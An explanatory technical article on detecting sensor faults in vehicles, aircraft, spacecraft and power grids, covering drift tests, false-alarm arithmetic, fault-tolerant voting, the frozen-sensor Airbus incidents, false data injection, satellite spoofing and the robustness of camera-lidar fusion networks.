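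The guarantee from traditional RAIM assumes that at most one satellite is faulty at a time, so a set of false signals that agree with one another can pass the check.

### Why slow drift escapes

The innovation test compares each reading with a prediction based on earlier readings from the same sensor. If the sensor drifts slowly, the prediction drifts with it.

Suppose a car follows another at a constant distance, its filter has a gain of 0.2, and its lidar drifts by 0.01 m per reading. Each update moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the reading, and the drift then adds 0.01 m to the gap between them. The innovation y therefore settles where 0.2·y = 0.01, at 0.05 m. After 1,000 readings the lidar is 10 m off and the estimate is 9.96 m off. If the lidar's noise is 0.1 m, S is 0.0125, and the drift contributes 0.05²/0.0125 = 0.2 to the test, far below the threshold of 6.63.

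Each innovation is too small to notice, but they all have the same sign. A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds them up:

C = max(0, previous C + y − k)

The allowance k stops ordinary noise from building up. With k set to 0.025 m and an alarm threshold of 2.75 m, the test would detect the drift after a little over 100 readings, when the estimate is about 1 m wrong. Noise alone would set off the alarm roughly once in a million readings.

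The test is much slower with a noisier sensor. If the noise were 1 m instead of 0.1 m, keeping the same rate of false alarms would delay detection to about 5,900 readings, by which time the estimate would be 59 m wrong. The test can also fail completely if the filter estimates the relative speed of the car ahead as well as its distance, as many do. Such a filter would attribute the drift to the other car pulling away by 0.01 m per reading. Its innovations would then average zero, so the cumulative sum would not reveal the drift. As Klymenko's proof implies, the lidar data alone cannot distinguish sensor drift from real movement.

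The more dependable remedy is to compare the sensor periodically with something that does not share its drift. Someone wearing a glucose sensor can do a blood test, and a car can compare its lidar with radar or with a landmark at a known distance. The longest safe interval between comparisons is the permitted error divided by the fastest expected drift. If the permitted error is 0.5 m and the sensor drifts by up to 0.01 m per reading, it must be checked at least every 50 readings.

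### When most alarms are false

Suppose one reading in 10,000 is faulty, and a check flags 99% of faulty readings and 1% of healthy ones. Out of a million readings, 100 are faulty, and the check flags 99 of them along with 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy readings. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. Detecting every fault would add just one real alarm, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half the alarms real.

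Real detectors show the same problem. In *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) tested standard algorithms on years of data from two spacecraft, using unusual events that engineers had marked. On all the monitored channels of the first mission, an isolation forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, detected 96.7% of the events. Its precision score, based on the share of its detections that were real, was below 0.001. The score is this low partly because the benchmark further penalises detectors that flag a lot of normal data, as *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) explains. Even so, the detector raised too many alarms for operators to work with.

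Adding channels makes false alarms more frequent. The first mission had 58 monitored channels. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 44%.

A persistence rule reduces false alarms by requiring several failures in a row. Suppose the example's faults last at least three readings, and one group of three in 10,000 is faulty. A check that needs three consecutive failures detects 0.99³, or 97%, of the faulty groups. If false alarms are independent, one healthy group in a million fails three times. A million groups would then produce 97 real alarms and about one false alarm.

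False alarms are often not independent, because spray from a lorry or a burst of electrical interference can affect many readings in a row. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, 0.25% of healthy groups fail three times. That produces 2,500 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of all alarms are real.

The rule also delays detection. At ten readings a second, three failures in a row take 0.2 seconds from the first to the last, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 6 m. Ten in a row take 0.9 seconds and 27 m. A fault that ends before the required number of failures goes undetected. How many failures to require depends on the system. The vanes on the Lion Air aircraft disagreed for whole flights, so waiting a few seconds to confirm the disagreement before disabling MCAS would have done little harm.

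### Diagnosing a perception system

A self-driving car has many components that can fail, and a single disagreement between their outputs rarely identifies the cause. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) built a monitor that combines many comparisons. They applied it to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator that provided the true position of every obstacle.

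Apollo has separate obstacle detectors for camera, lidar and radar, and a fusion module that merges their results. This gives four lists of obstacles and six ways to pair them. The monitor ran three tests on each pair, 18 in all. The first test failed if the lists had different numbers of obstacles in the area both sensors covered, the second if matched obstacles were at least 2.5 m apart, and the third if matched obstacles had different labels, such as car and pedestrian.

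The monitor then searched for the set of failures that best explained the test results. If the camera's readings conflict with those from both lidar and radar, and the lidar and radar readings match, a camera failure is the most likely explanation. The main version used a factor graph, a probabilistic model of how strongly each test result points to each failure, which allows for unreliable tests. Antonante and colleagues trained it on 1,320 labelled samples, tested it on 165, and compared it with graph neural networks and two simple rules.

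| Method | Accuracy in identifying failures | Accuracy in detecting that something failed |
|---|---|---|
| Blame both sides of each failed test | 84.9% | 89.1% |
| Blame the sensor ranked less reliable | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| GraphSAGE, the best neural network at identification | 92.8% | 76.7% |
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |

The factor graph was less than one percentage point more accurate than a fixed ranking of the sensors at identifying failures, a small margin on 165 samples. It was clearly worse than the simple rules at plain detection because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. Its identification accuracy also overstates its sensitivity, because most possible failures were absent most of the time and a method can score well by correctly reporting them absent. Antonante and colleagues report that 85% of the failures it identified were real, and that it found 67% of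 the failures present.

They also calculated how many simultaneous failures the 18 tests could identify with certainty. The number is five if every test fails whenever something it checks is wrong, and three if a test might pass when everything it checks is wrong, as when two detectors miss the same obstacle. It is zero for the tests that are easiest to build, which might pass whenever anything they check is wrong.

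In another scenario, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it but the camera did not, which raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. At closer range, however, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. For a few metres, the camera and lidar both missed it, so their lists agreed and the alarm stopped until the radar picked up the deer again. A car that responded only to the current alarm would have had no warning of the deer over that stretch. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test should take into account that an obstacle is unlikely to vanish when it leaves a sensor's view.

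Comparisons like these need several sensors, but some systems have only one. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated spacecraft that navigates around an asteroid with a single camera. The method calculates six properties of the images, such as sharpness and the number of recognisable features, and simulates what they would be under three possible faults: a fast-moving scene, a damaged lens and poor lighting. It then compares the simulated values with the actual ones and updates the probability of each fault. For example, if only two faults are possible and they start out equally likely, and the actual values are four times as probable under lens damage as under the other fault, the probability of lens damage rises from 50% to 80%.

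When different faults would produce similar readings, the spacecraft can turn slightly to make the readings differ. For example, a damaged patch on the lens stays in the same place in the image as the camera moves, whereas a shadow on the asteroid shifts. Han and colleagues' software searches for the rotation that best distinguishes the possible faults without taking the spacecraft too far off course. Severe faults did not require such a rotation, since even fixed thresholds identified them within 0.4 seconds. Only the version that chose its own rotations identified mild faults.

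The experiment tested three known faults, one at a time, in the same simulator that generated the predictions. The fault probabilities always add up to one, so when the method diagnoses a fault that is not on its list, it attributes that fault to one of the three listed.

### Learned anomaly detectors and their benchmarks

An anomaly detector that learns what normal data look like can flag departures from them without a list of faults. Telemanom, a neural network that Kotowski and colleagues adapted for the spacecraft data, forecasts each channel and flags large forecasting errors. This is much like an innovation test, except that the prediction is learned.

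On six channels of the first mission, a version that discards weaker detections had a precision of 0.999 and found 42% of the events. On the full set of channels, it found 87%, but its precision was only 0.05. These figures are not directly comparable because the two test sets contain different events. However, Kotowski and colleagues confirmed in a separate test that training on all the channels made the version that keeps weaker detections much less precise on the original six.

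In the second mission, 613 of the 644 marked events were planned or expected, such as manoeuvres and resets. A simple isolation forest using short windows of data scored higher than the neural networks on a subset of channels, mainly because most events in that subset were sudden, obvious changes of this kind. The algorithms could detect unusual events, but none accurately distinguished the nine real anomalies in the test data from the planned events.

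Nguyen and colleagues' later results on the same data are weak evidence for any of the methods. They report that a neural network trained on labelled anomalies found 1% of anomalies on the six channels and 63% on the full set, with precision above 0.8 in both cases. They define accuracy so that it can never exceed the share of anomalies found, but they list an accuracy of 0.90 for the network that found 1%. They also report identical results for another model on two different missions.

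The usual way of scoring detectors has been a bigger problem. Under a convention called point adjustment, a detector that flags even one reading during a fault gets credit for finding every faulty reading in it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 readings are faulty, all in one stretch, and a detector flags 5% of readings at random. It flags about five faulty readings and 45 healthy ones, so its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of faulty readings found, is 0.07 out of 1. With point adjustment, it gets credit for all 100 faulty readings, and its score rises to 0.82.

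Researchers have since proposed stricter scores. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them with random detectors on 250 data series. Under the popular affiliation F1 score, a single random run scored within 10% of the best real detector on 11% of the series. This share rose to about a quarter when Lyu kept the best of three random runs, as researchers sometimes do with their own models, and to 98% with the best of 41. Random detectors came close much less often under scores based on precision and recall across all thresholds. Lyu recommends using those scores and disclosing how many runs were made to get a result.

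The test data have also made complicated models look better than they are. *EngineAD* (2026), which introduces a dataset of real vehicle engine faults, lists trivial anomalies, wrong labels and unrealistic proportions of faults among the criticisms of earlier benchmarks. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2025) found that advanced neural networks perform about as well on current benchmarks as an algorithm that only looks for extreme values in individual features, which is in effect a range check. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) and *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) both cite research in which simple methods beat elaborate ones under stricter evaluation. One of the simple methods is principal component analysis, which learns the linear relationships between channels.

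Engineers should run a range check and a simple linear model on their own data before adopting a neural network, and count how many false alarms each one raises per day. They also need to check the detector's training data. If a sensor has had the same bias since it was installed, every training example from it contains that bias, and the detector will treat it as normal. The detector might then raise an alarm when someone calibrates the sensor.

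## When several sensors agree on a wrong value

If three sensors measure the same distance and two agree, software usually trusts those two. This works as long as only one sensor is wrong at a time. Engineers know how many sensors a system needs to tolerate a given number of faults, but a single cause can corrupt the majority at once, as ice did on two Airbus aircraft. An attacker can also falsify several readings so that they are consistent with each other.

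### How many faults a vote can tolerate

The simplest vote takes the median, the middle of the readings. If sensors A, B and C read 60 m, 64 m and 60.3 m, the median is 60.3 m. If B read 6,000 m instead, the median would still be 60.3 m, while the average would be 2,040 m. When one of three sensors is faulty, the median always stays within the range from the lower healthy reading to the higher one.

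Unlike inverse-variance weighting, the median doesn't depend on an estimate of the noise. With three healthy sensors that each have 1 m of noise, the median is slightly less precise than the average, with a typical error of 0.67 m instead of 0.58 m. A neural network that takes in all three readings isn't guaranteed to limit the effect of one faulty reading as the median does, so software has to take the median before the readings reach the network.

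A median needs 2f + 1 sensors to tolerate f faults, so that the healthy ones are always in the majority. This assumes that one reliable computer collects the readings and votes. If that computer might fail too, designers use several, which must then agree on what each sensor or computer reported.

Agreement is harder because a faulty computer can send different values to different recipients. The computer need not be malicious, since a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1 can register as 0 on one machine and as 1 on another. Suppose computer P sends Q a distance of 60 m and sends R a distance of 20 m. When Q and R exchange the values they received, R reports 20 m. Q can't determine whether P sent two different values or R is misreporting what P sent.

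A fourth computer, S, resolves this. If P sends 60 m to Q and S but 20 m to R, all three exchange what they received, and each ends up with two reports of 60 m and one of 20 m, so they all settle on 60 m. If S is faulty instead of P, Q and R still have two correct reports each and outvote S. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in 1982 that tolerating f such faults requires at least 3f + 1 computers when messages carry no proof of who wrote them. With digital signatures, Q and R could show each other exactly what P had signed, and three computers could agree despite one fault.

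| Task | Number needed for f faults | f = 1 | f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | f + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Take a median in one reliable computer | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Agree among computers over unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |

### Voting with intervals

Sensors of unequal quality shouldn't get equal weight. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Keith Marzullo developed a method in which each sensor reports an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working correctly. With four sensors and at most one fault, the true value must lie in at least three of the intervals. The method returns the range from the lowest point contained in at least three intervals to the highest.

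In the table, sensor D is faulty and sends different intervals to two computers. All values are in metres.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 58–64 | 58–64 |
| B | 59–65 | 59–65 |
| C | 58–60 | 58–60 |
| D (faulty) | 59–65 | 66–72 |
| Marzullo's result | 59–64 | 59–60 |
| Midpoint of that result | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| Brooks–Iyengar estimate | 60.6 | 59.5 |

Both of Marzullo's results contain the true value, which lies between 59 and 60 m, where A, B and C overlap. But if each computer acts on the midpoint of its result, the two will use distances that differ by 2 m.

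Richard Brooks and S. Sitharama Iyengar published an algorithm in 1996 that reduces this gap. It counts how many intervals cover each stretch and averages the stretches' midpoints, weighted by those counts. For computer 1, all four intervals cover 59–60 m and three cover 60–64 m, so the estimate is (4 × 59.5 + 3 × 62)/7 = 60.6 m. The two computers now differ by 1.1 m instead of 2 m. The algorithm tolerates faults in fewer than a third of the participants.

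Both methods rely on the stated widths. A sensor with a stated width of ±1 m but a 4 m bias counts as a fault and uses up the allowance. The wide default interval recommended earlier for an untested sensor avoids this, but makes the sensor nearly useless as a voter. Suppose A reports 59–61 m, B reports 65–67 m and an untested C reports 40–90 m. C's interval overlaps both, so the method returns 59–67 m and doesn't show which of the other two is wrong.

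### Two aircraft with frozen sensors

Airbus A320-family aircraft have three angle-of-attack sensors, one more than the 737 MAX that flew as Lion Air 610. If the measured angle passes a threshold, the A320's computers take over part of the pitch control and hold the nose down to stop the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

On 27 November 2008, an A320 operated by XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan as Flight 888T to check the aircraft's systems at the end of a lease, according to BEA, France's accident investigation bureau. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors, and water got into at least two of them. The investigators' findings, reproduced in Albright's case study for pilots, were that the water froze in cruise and locked sensors 1 and 2 at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. The monitoring system gave no warning because both sensors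 had stopped at almost the same time and angle.

The crew then decided to check the stall protection by slowing down until it activated. They did this at about 3,000 feet, far below the 14,000 feet in Airbus's manual. The captain let the speed fall and waited, but the protection could not activate because the measured angle was frozen. The minimum speeds on the crew's display were also wrong, because the computers derived them from the same frozen angle. As the aircraft slowed, the displayed minimums fell in proportion to the airspeed. A minimum speed shown at 80% of the airspeed would have stayed at 80% however slowly the aircraft flew.

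The stall warning sounded at 99 knots and, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, came from sensor 3. The captain added power, but the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up, and nobody moved it back by hand. The aircraft crashed into the sea about a minute later, killing all seven people on board. The investigators blamed the improvised test as well as the sensors.

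Six years later, on 5 November 2014, the same kind of failure had the opposite effect. A Lufthansa A321 carrying 109 people was climbing out of Bilbao when sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees. The *Interim Report* (2015) from BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, explains that the threshold for stall protection falls as an aircraft's speed rises relative to the speed of sound. At Mach 0.675 the threshold had dropped to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen value. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers pitched the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft wasn't stalling.

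The co-pilot pulled the sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft still descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over and stopped the descent about 4,000 feet lower. By then the aircraft was flying at Mach 0.79, which lowered the threshold further, and the captain had to keep pulling to stay level. EASA, the European aviation regulator, later warned that in the worst case even pulling the stick fully back could not counteract such a nose-down order.

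### What happened to the third sensor

According to BFU, the A321's flight-control computers compared all three angles, but used only sensors 1 and 2 in their calculations as long as neither had been rejected. Sensor 3 therefore had no influence on the order to descend, so the dive wasn't caused by two bad sensors outvoting a good one. The computers did reject sensor 3 as faulty, but not until 62 seconds after the autopilot was off.

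The comparison measured each angle's distance from the average of all three. When two sensors shared a wrong value, it was bound to single out the healthy one, which is always twice as far from the average as the other two. For example, if two sensors are stuck at 4.5 degrees and the third correctly reads 1.5, the average is 3.5. The correct reading is then 2 degrees from the average, and each wrong one is only 1 degree from it.

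This also misled the diagnosis. A maintenance message named sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off its air data unit if necessary. The crew did so, with no effect. The technicians suggested that the other two sensors might be frozen only after they looked at the measured angles. Nearly an hour after the dive began, the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2. Because sensor 3 had already been rejected, the flight-control computers no longer had enough valid angles to run the protection. It switched off, and the aircraft flew normally again.

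It is less clear whether the computers on Flight 888T rejected sensor 3. Some popular accounts say they did, but the findings that Albright reproduces do not mention a rejection. They attribute the loss of the protection to the blockage of sensors 1 and 2, and cite the stall warning, which sounded at close to the correct angle, as evidence that sensor 3 was working. If the A320 used the same logic as the A321, sensor 3 would not have affected the protection whether or not the computers rejected it.

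Giving sensor 3 an equal vote would not have helped in either case, because the median of two nearly identical wrong values and one right value is wrong. Other information could have helped. On the A321, the flight recorder showed that the two frozen angles stayed constant for more than six minutes before the dive, whereas a working vane moves with the air and the aircraft's manoeuvres. On Flight 888T, one computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. The two estimates disagreed and a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew did not notice it.

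BFU reports that Airbus responded to the A321 incident with a procedure for switching off two of the three air data units, and that EASA made the procedure mandatory the next day. Switching off the units disables stall protection but leaves the pilots in control. A later US Department of Transportation rule required airlines to replace certain sensors and test the heating of others.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

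Safety engineers often estimate the effect of common-cause faults with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each sensor's failures comes from causes that disable all the sensors together, while the rest are independent. If each sensor has a probability p of failing during a mission, a vote among three fails with a probability of roughly:

3·((1 − β)·p)² + β·p

The first term is the chance that two of the three sensors fail independently, and the second is the chance of a shared failure. The table uses a β of 5%.

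| Chance that one sensor fails | Vote fails through independent faults | Vote fails through a shared fault | Shared part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 270 in a million | 500 in a million | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 in a million | 50 in a million | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 in a million | 5 in a million | 99.5% |

As sensors become more reliable, the independent term shrinks with the square of p and the shared term only in proportion to p, so the shared term makes up more of the total. When p is 1 in 1,000, anyone assuming full independence would expect three failures in a million missions instead of 53.

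Adding more sensors of the same kind barely helps. Going from three sensors to five reduces the total from 53 in a million to 50. Keeping three sensors and cutting β from 5% to 1% reduces it to 13 in a million.

The model's weak point is the value of β. Shared failures are rare, so engineers usually have to estimate β from experience with similar equipment, and the right value depends on circumstances that the model leaves out. For example, 5% would be far too low for sensors that one crew has just rinsed without covers.

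### Sensors that work differently

Engineers usually reduce β by measuring the same quantity by different physical means. Ice that jams a vane doesn't affect an angle of attack calculated from the aircraft's speed, weight and acceleration. Fog that scatters a lidar's light barely affects a radar.

Dissimilar sensors rarely agree as closely as identical ones, so comparing them requires a wider tolerance. Suppose a vane has 0.3 degrees of noise and the calculated angle has an error of 1.5 degrees. Their difference has a standard deviation of √(0.09 + 2.25) = 1.53 degrees, so the innovation test at the 0.1% level allows them to differ by 5 degrees. The same test allows two identical vanes to differ by only 1.4 degrees. Comparing a vane with the calculated angle would easily detect Lion Air's 21-degree bias, but it would miss many errors of 3 or 4 degrees that comparing two vanes would catch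 if only one vane was wrong.

Different types of sensor, such as a camera, a lidar and a radar, can also share a power supply, a clock, a mounting or a dirty patch of bumper. If the clock is wrong, all three can give an obstacle the same wrong timestamp. Their learned detectors may also share a training set, and if it contained no overturned lorries, all of them may fail to recognise one. In Antonante and colleagues' simulation, the camera and lidar both missed the deer, so agreement between different types of sensor isn't proof either. Designers therefore have to trace each reading from the physical effect to the decision and list whatever the paths share, instead of counting the types of sensor.

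### Readings falsified to fit together

Ice can cause several sensors to agree on a wrong value, and so can an attacker who deliberately alters their readings. The mathematics of consistency checks shows exactly which falsified readings the checks can't detect.

Many systems estimate a set of unknown quantities x from a larger set of readings z:

z = Hx + e

The matrix H gives the expected reading of each sensor for a given x, and e is noise. The software calculates the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then checks the residual, z − Hx̂, for signs of bad data. Power grid operators use this method to estimate voltages across the network.

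Suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any set of errors. These are the readings that healthy sensors would produce if the true state were x + c. A least-squares estimate therefore moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This equals the old residual, so any test based on it gives the same result as before, however large c is and however strict the threshold. Liu, Ning and Reiter described this false data injection attack on power grids in 2009.

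Suppose two pipes join into one, and meters on all three measure the flow. The inflow meters read 101 and 50 cubic metres an hour and the outflow meter reads 150, a mismatch of 1, which is within the noise. If someone raises only the first reading by 20, the mismatch grows to 21 and the check catches it. If they also raise the outflow reading by 20, the meters show 121, 50 and 170, so the mismatch is 1 again and the check misses both errors.

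An accidental fault can have the same form. If all three meters read 2% too high because a technician calibrated them against the same faulty reference, true flows of 100, 50 and 150 appear as 102, 51 and 153. The first two readings still add up to the third, so comparing the three meters cannot reveal the error.

The defence is to protect some readings so that an attacker can't change them. Protecting only the third meter is not enough, since an attacker could still add 20 to the first reading and subtract 20 from the second, which leaves the total unchanged. But if the first and third meters are both secure, any change to the second creates a mismatch. In general, the protected readings must be enough on their own to determine every unknown. This requires at least as many protected readings as unknowns, and they must be in the right places.

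Secure meters must also be accurate, and protecting the data link doesn't help if someone tampers with the sensor itself. Adding a measurement based on different physics makes an attack harder. If the joined pipe fills a tank, the tank's level should rise at the rate implied by the meter readings. An attacker would also have to falsify the level and keep it consistent with the flows for hours.

Systems made of several learned models face a similar problem, because each model may treat another's output as a measurement. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulated a power grid run by three programs: one forecast demand and solar output, one estimated voltages, and one controlled batteries and generators. It inserted errors into the messages between the programs and trained a neural network to find them by comparing each message with the meter readings and a simplified physical model of the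 grid.

The network scored 0.846 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision with the share of errors found. The best of six other detectors scored 0.837, too small a difference to show which is better. A simpler consistency check that was given the permitted error for each quantity scored 0.874. Messages that were out of date but internally consistent mostly went undetected. They can be hard to spot because their values did fit together when the program sent them.

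Besides detecting errors, Bahi and Masrur's system corrected unsafe commands before carrying them out. On the test days, it kept every point on the grid within its permitted voltage range, while 0.07% of simulated voltages fell outside that range without protection. Simpler detectors combined with the same corrections did nearly as well, so correcting the commands may have mattered more than the choice of detector. These results come from simulations, and the inserted errors were not designed to evade this detector.

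### False positions from satellite signals

Satellite navigation is the most familiar case of consistent false readings. A spoofer that imitates the signals from all the satellites can make every measured distance fit the same false position, so RAIM detects no fault. Jamming, which drowns out the signals, is easier to notice because the receiver can no longer compute a position.

One false position can also spread through a vehicle's systems. An aircraft's clock, moving map, terrain warnings and ADS-B broadcasts may all use the same receiver, so several displays can agree because they share a source. A ship has the same weakness if its electronic chart, autopilot and identification transmitter depend on one receiver.

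Europe's Galileo system offers a partial defence, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication. Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and clock data with a short code computed from a secret key, and releases the key later. The receiver then uses the key to check the code, and confirms that the key belongs to a chain that Galileo's operators have signed. After a key is released, an attacker can't use it to forge a message that looks current, as long as the receiver's own clock is roughly correct.

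This kind of authentication shows that the data came from Galileo, but not that the calculated position is right. A genuine signal that arrives one microsecond late makes the satellite appear 300 m further away. A reflection from a building can cause such a delay, and so can an attacker who records real signals and rebroadcasts them. A satellite with a faulty clock would also transmit authenticated data that led to a wrong position. And if a receiver combines Galileo with systems that lack authentication, it can still accept false signals from them.

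An inertial navigation system provides an independent check on the satellite position. It calculates movement from accelerometers and gyroscopes and receives no radio signals, so a spoofer can't interfere with it directly. A sudden jump of 50 nautical miles in the satellite position would be obvious by comparison. But inertial systems drift, and if one drifts by up to 1 nautical mile an hour, a false signal that shifts the satellite position more slowly than that looks the same as ordinary drift.

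Many aircraft also use satellite positions to correct the inertial system as they fly. This keeps the drift small in normal conditions, but during spoofing it passes the false position to the system that was meant to reveal the error. For the comparison to remain useful, at least one inertial solution has to run without satellite corrections, even though it will be less accurate on most flights. Ships can check their satellite position against radar echoes from the coast, bearings on landmarks or the depth of the water, none of which depends on satellites.

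## Neural networks trained and run on degraded sensors

Filters and votes combine finished readings, such as two distances, by rules that an engineer can inspect. Many driving systems instead feed camera images and lidar points into one neural network, which learns from examples how to combine them without being given each sensor's accuracy. Such a network usually detects more objects than one that uses a single sensor, but it can stop working when one sensor fails, even if the other still works. Sensor faults can also enter the training data, and ordinary testing may not reveal them.

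### A shared map of features

A common design converts the data from both sensors to a bird's-eye view, a grid of the ground around the car seen from above. Each cell holds features, which are numbers the network has learned to compute because they help it recognise objects.

Each lidar point has a measured position, so it is easy to place in the grid, but a camera pixel gives only a direction. In a method called Lift, Splat, Shoot, the network estimates how likely each distance is and spreads the pixel's features along the line of sight in proportion. If it estimates a 70% chance that the object in a pixel is 20 m away and a 30% chance that it is 22 m away, the cell at 20 m gets 70% of the pixel's features and the cell at 22 m gets the rest. Finding the right cells also requires accurate extrinsic calibration, the measured position and orientation of the camera relative to the lidar and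 the car.

The network then combines the two sets of features in each cell, and later layers turn them into a list of boxes, each with a position, an object type and a confidence. Most of the experiments below started from BEVFusion, a widely used network of this kind.

Researchers usually score these networks by mean average precision (mAP). They sort a detector's boxes by confidence and work down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that match a real object) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all object types. On a scale of 0 to 100, a detector that finds only half the objects but makes no false detections scores about 50.

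### How a network comes to depend on lidar

*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tested BEVFusion on the nuScenes driving dataset. BEVFusion scored 66.9 mAP with lidar and cameras, 56.2 with all six cameras blacked out, and 0.0 without lidar. A camera-only detector scored 32.6 on the same data, so the images contained plenty of information that BEVFusion failed to use.

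A network trained to draw correct boxes around objects can reduce its errors quickly by relying on lidar, which measures positions directly, and learning little from the cameras. Researchers call this modality dominance. The layers that combine lidar and camera features have also never processed an empty point cloud. When the lidar fails, the values in every grid cell change at once to a pattern that was absent from training, and the camera features can't compensate. Some designs also use lidar distances to help place camera features in the grid, so losing the lidar degrades both sets of features.

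Researchers have known about this weakness for years. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) introduced software that adds sensor faults to existing driving datasets, and found that fusion networks withstood camera faults better than lidar faults. In 2023, Dong and colleagues published a benchmark of 27 types of simulated corruption. Greater accuracy alone has not solved the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, SparseFusion scored 70.9 with both sensors, but it too fell to 0.0 without lidar.

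### Misaligned and late data

Software can also put accurate sensor data in the wrong place. If a camera's yaw, its left-right angle, is wrong by an angle θ, the estimated position of an object at distance d shifts sideways by d·tan θ. At 50 m, an error of 1° shifts the position by 0.87 m and an error of 5° by 4.4 m, more than the width of a typical traffic lane. At 10 m, the shifts are 0.17 m and 0.87 m, so a camera that seems well aligned for nearby objects may still produce large position errors for distant ones.

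A delay between sensors displaces anything moving relative to the car. If the camera image is 0.1 seconds older than the lidar scan, a vehicle crossing at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m between the two, so the network receives the vehicle's colour and shape in one place and its lidar points in another.

Some networks work in the opposite direction, from the grid to the images. They take a point in a grid cell, calculate which pixel should show it and fetch the features from there. *NCGR* (2026) explains that a wrong camera angle makes such a network fetch features from the wrong part of the image. Its correction improved detection under severe camera misalignment and did not notably worsen it when the cameras were correctly aligned.

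Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFUSION*, measured how several faults affect BEVFusion with *MultiCorrupt* (2024), a benchmark that adds simulated corruptions to nuScenes. They reported the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in the position, size, direction and speed of the predicted boxes. BEVFusion scored 70.3 on clean data. The table also includes the version of their network, SB-BEVFusion, that averages the camera and lidar features.

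| Simulated fault | BEVFusion, mild | BEVFusion, medium | BEVFusion, severe | SB-BEVFusion, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned sensors | 58.4 | 49.4 | 42.4 | 44.1 |
| Sensors out of step in time | 62.8 | 53.9 | 46.8 | 47.1 |
| Fewer lidar beams | 63.4 | 48.2 | 30.5 | 31.9 |
| Fog | 64.8 | 59.8 | 34.5 | 35.7 |
| Motion blur | 66.9 | 58.7 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

Misalignment was the most damaging of the five faults at the mild level. Under severe misalignment, BEVFusion scored 42.4, lower than the 53.6 it scored without cameras. If the simulation left the lidar points in their true positions, then wrongly placed camera features were worse than having no camera features.

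Averaging the features raised the mean score over all 15 combinations of fault and severity only from 52.7 to 53.2. Another version, which combines the features with a mechanism called cross-attention, scored slightly below BEVFusion at all three levels of spatial misalignment. This contradicts Essl and colleagues' claim that it was consistently better under misalignment.

### Weather

Zhang and colleagues also tested simulated weather at five levels of severity. At the highest level, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 66.9 to 62.1 at night, 56.3 in glare, 50.0 in fog, 37.4 in rain and 0.5 in snow. The night setting darkened the images but left the lidar data unchanged, which explains the small loss at night. The mAP of DETR3D, a camera-only detector, fell from 34.3 to 2.0 in the same darkness.

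The simulated snow corrupted the images and added false lidar points. At the second-highest level, BEVFusion scored 7.0 and CenterPoint, a lidar-only detector, scored 11.9. In clear conditions, CenterPoint was more than ten points worse than BEVFusion. A second sensor can therefore hurt performance when both sensors are degraded, although the two detectors differ in other ways, so the cameras may not account for the whole gap.

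### Training with sensors switched off

The simplest remedy is sensor dropout, which removes one sensor's data from some training examples so that the network has to learn from the other. Zhang and colleagues used both sensors in half the examples, only the cameras in a quarter and only the lidar in a quarter.

Dropout by itself did BEVFusion more harm than good. The score without lidar rose from 0.0 to 12.1, but the score with both sensors fell from 66.9 to 56.1, the score without cameras fell from 56.2 to 44.1, and the score with only four lidar beams fell from 41.2 to 18.1. A car with this network would detect fewer objects in normal driving and gain only a poor backup for the rare times when its lidar failed.

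Training with dropout need not reduce accuracy on clean data this much. Essl and colleagues trained SB-BEVFusion on a mixture of data from both sensors, lidar alone and cameras alone. They started from a trained network and froze the parts that process each sensor's data separately, which may have protected its accuracy on clean data. SB-BEVFusion scored 67.4 mAP with both sensors, 64.5 with only lidar and 20.0 with only cameras, compared with BEVFusion's 66.9, 56.4 and 1.1. Another network, UniBEV, scored 35.0 with only cameras but 64.2 with both sensors.

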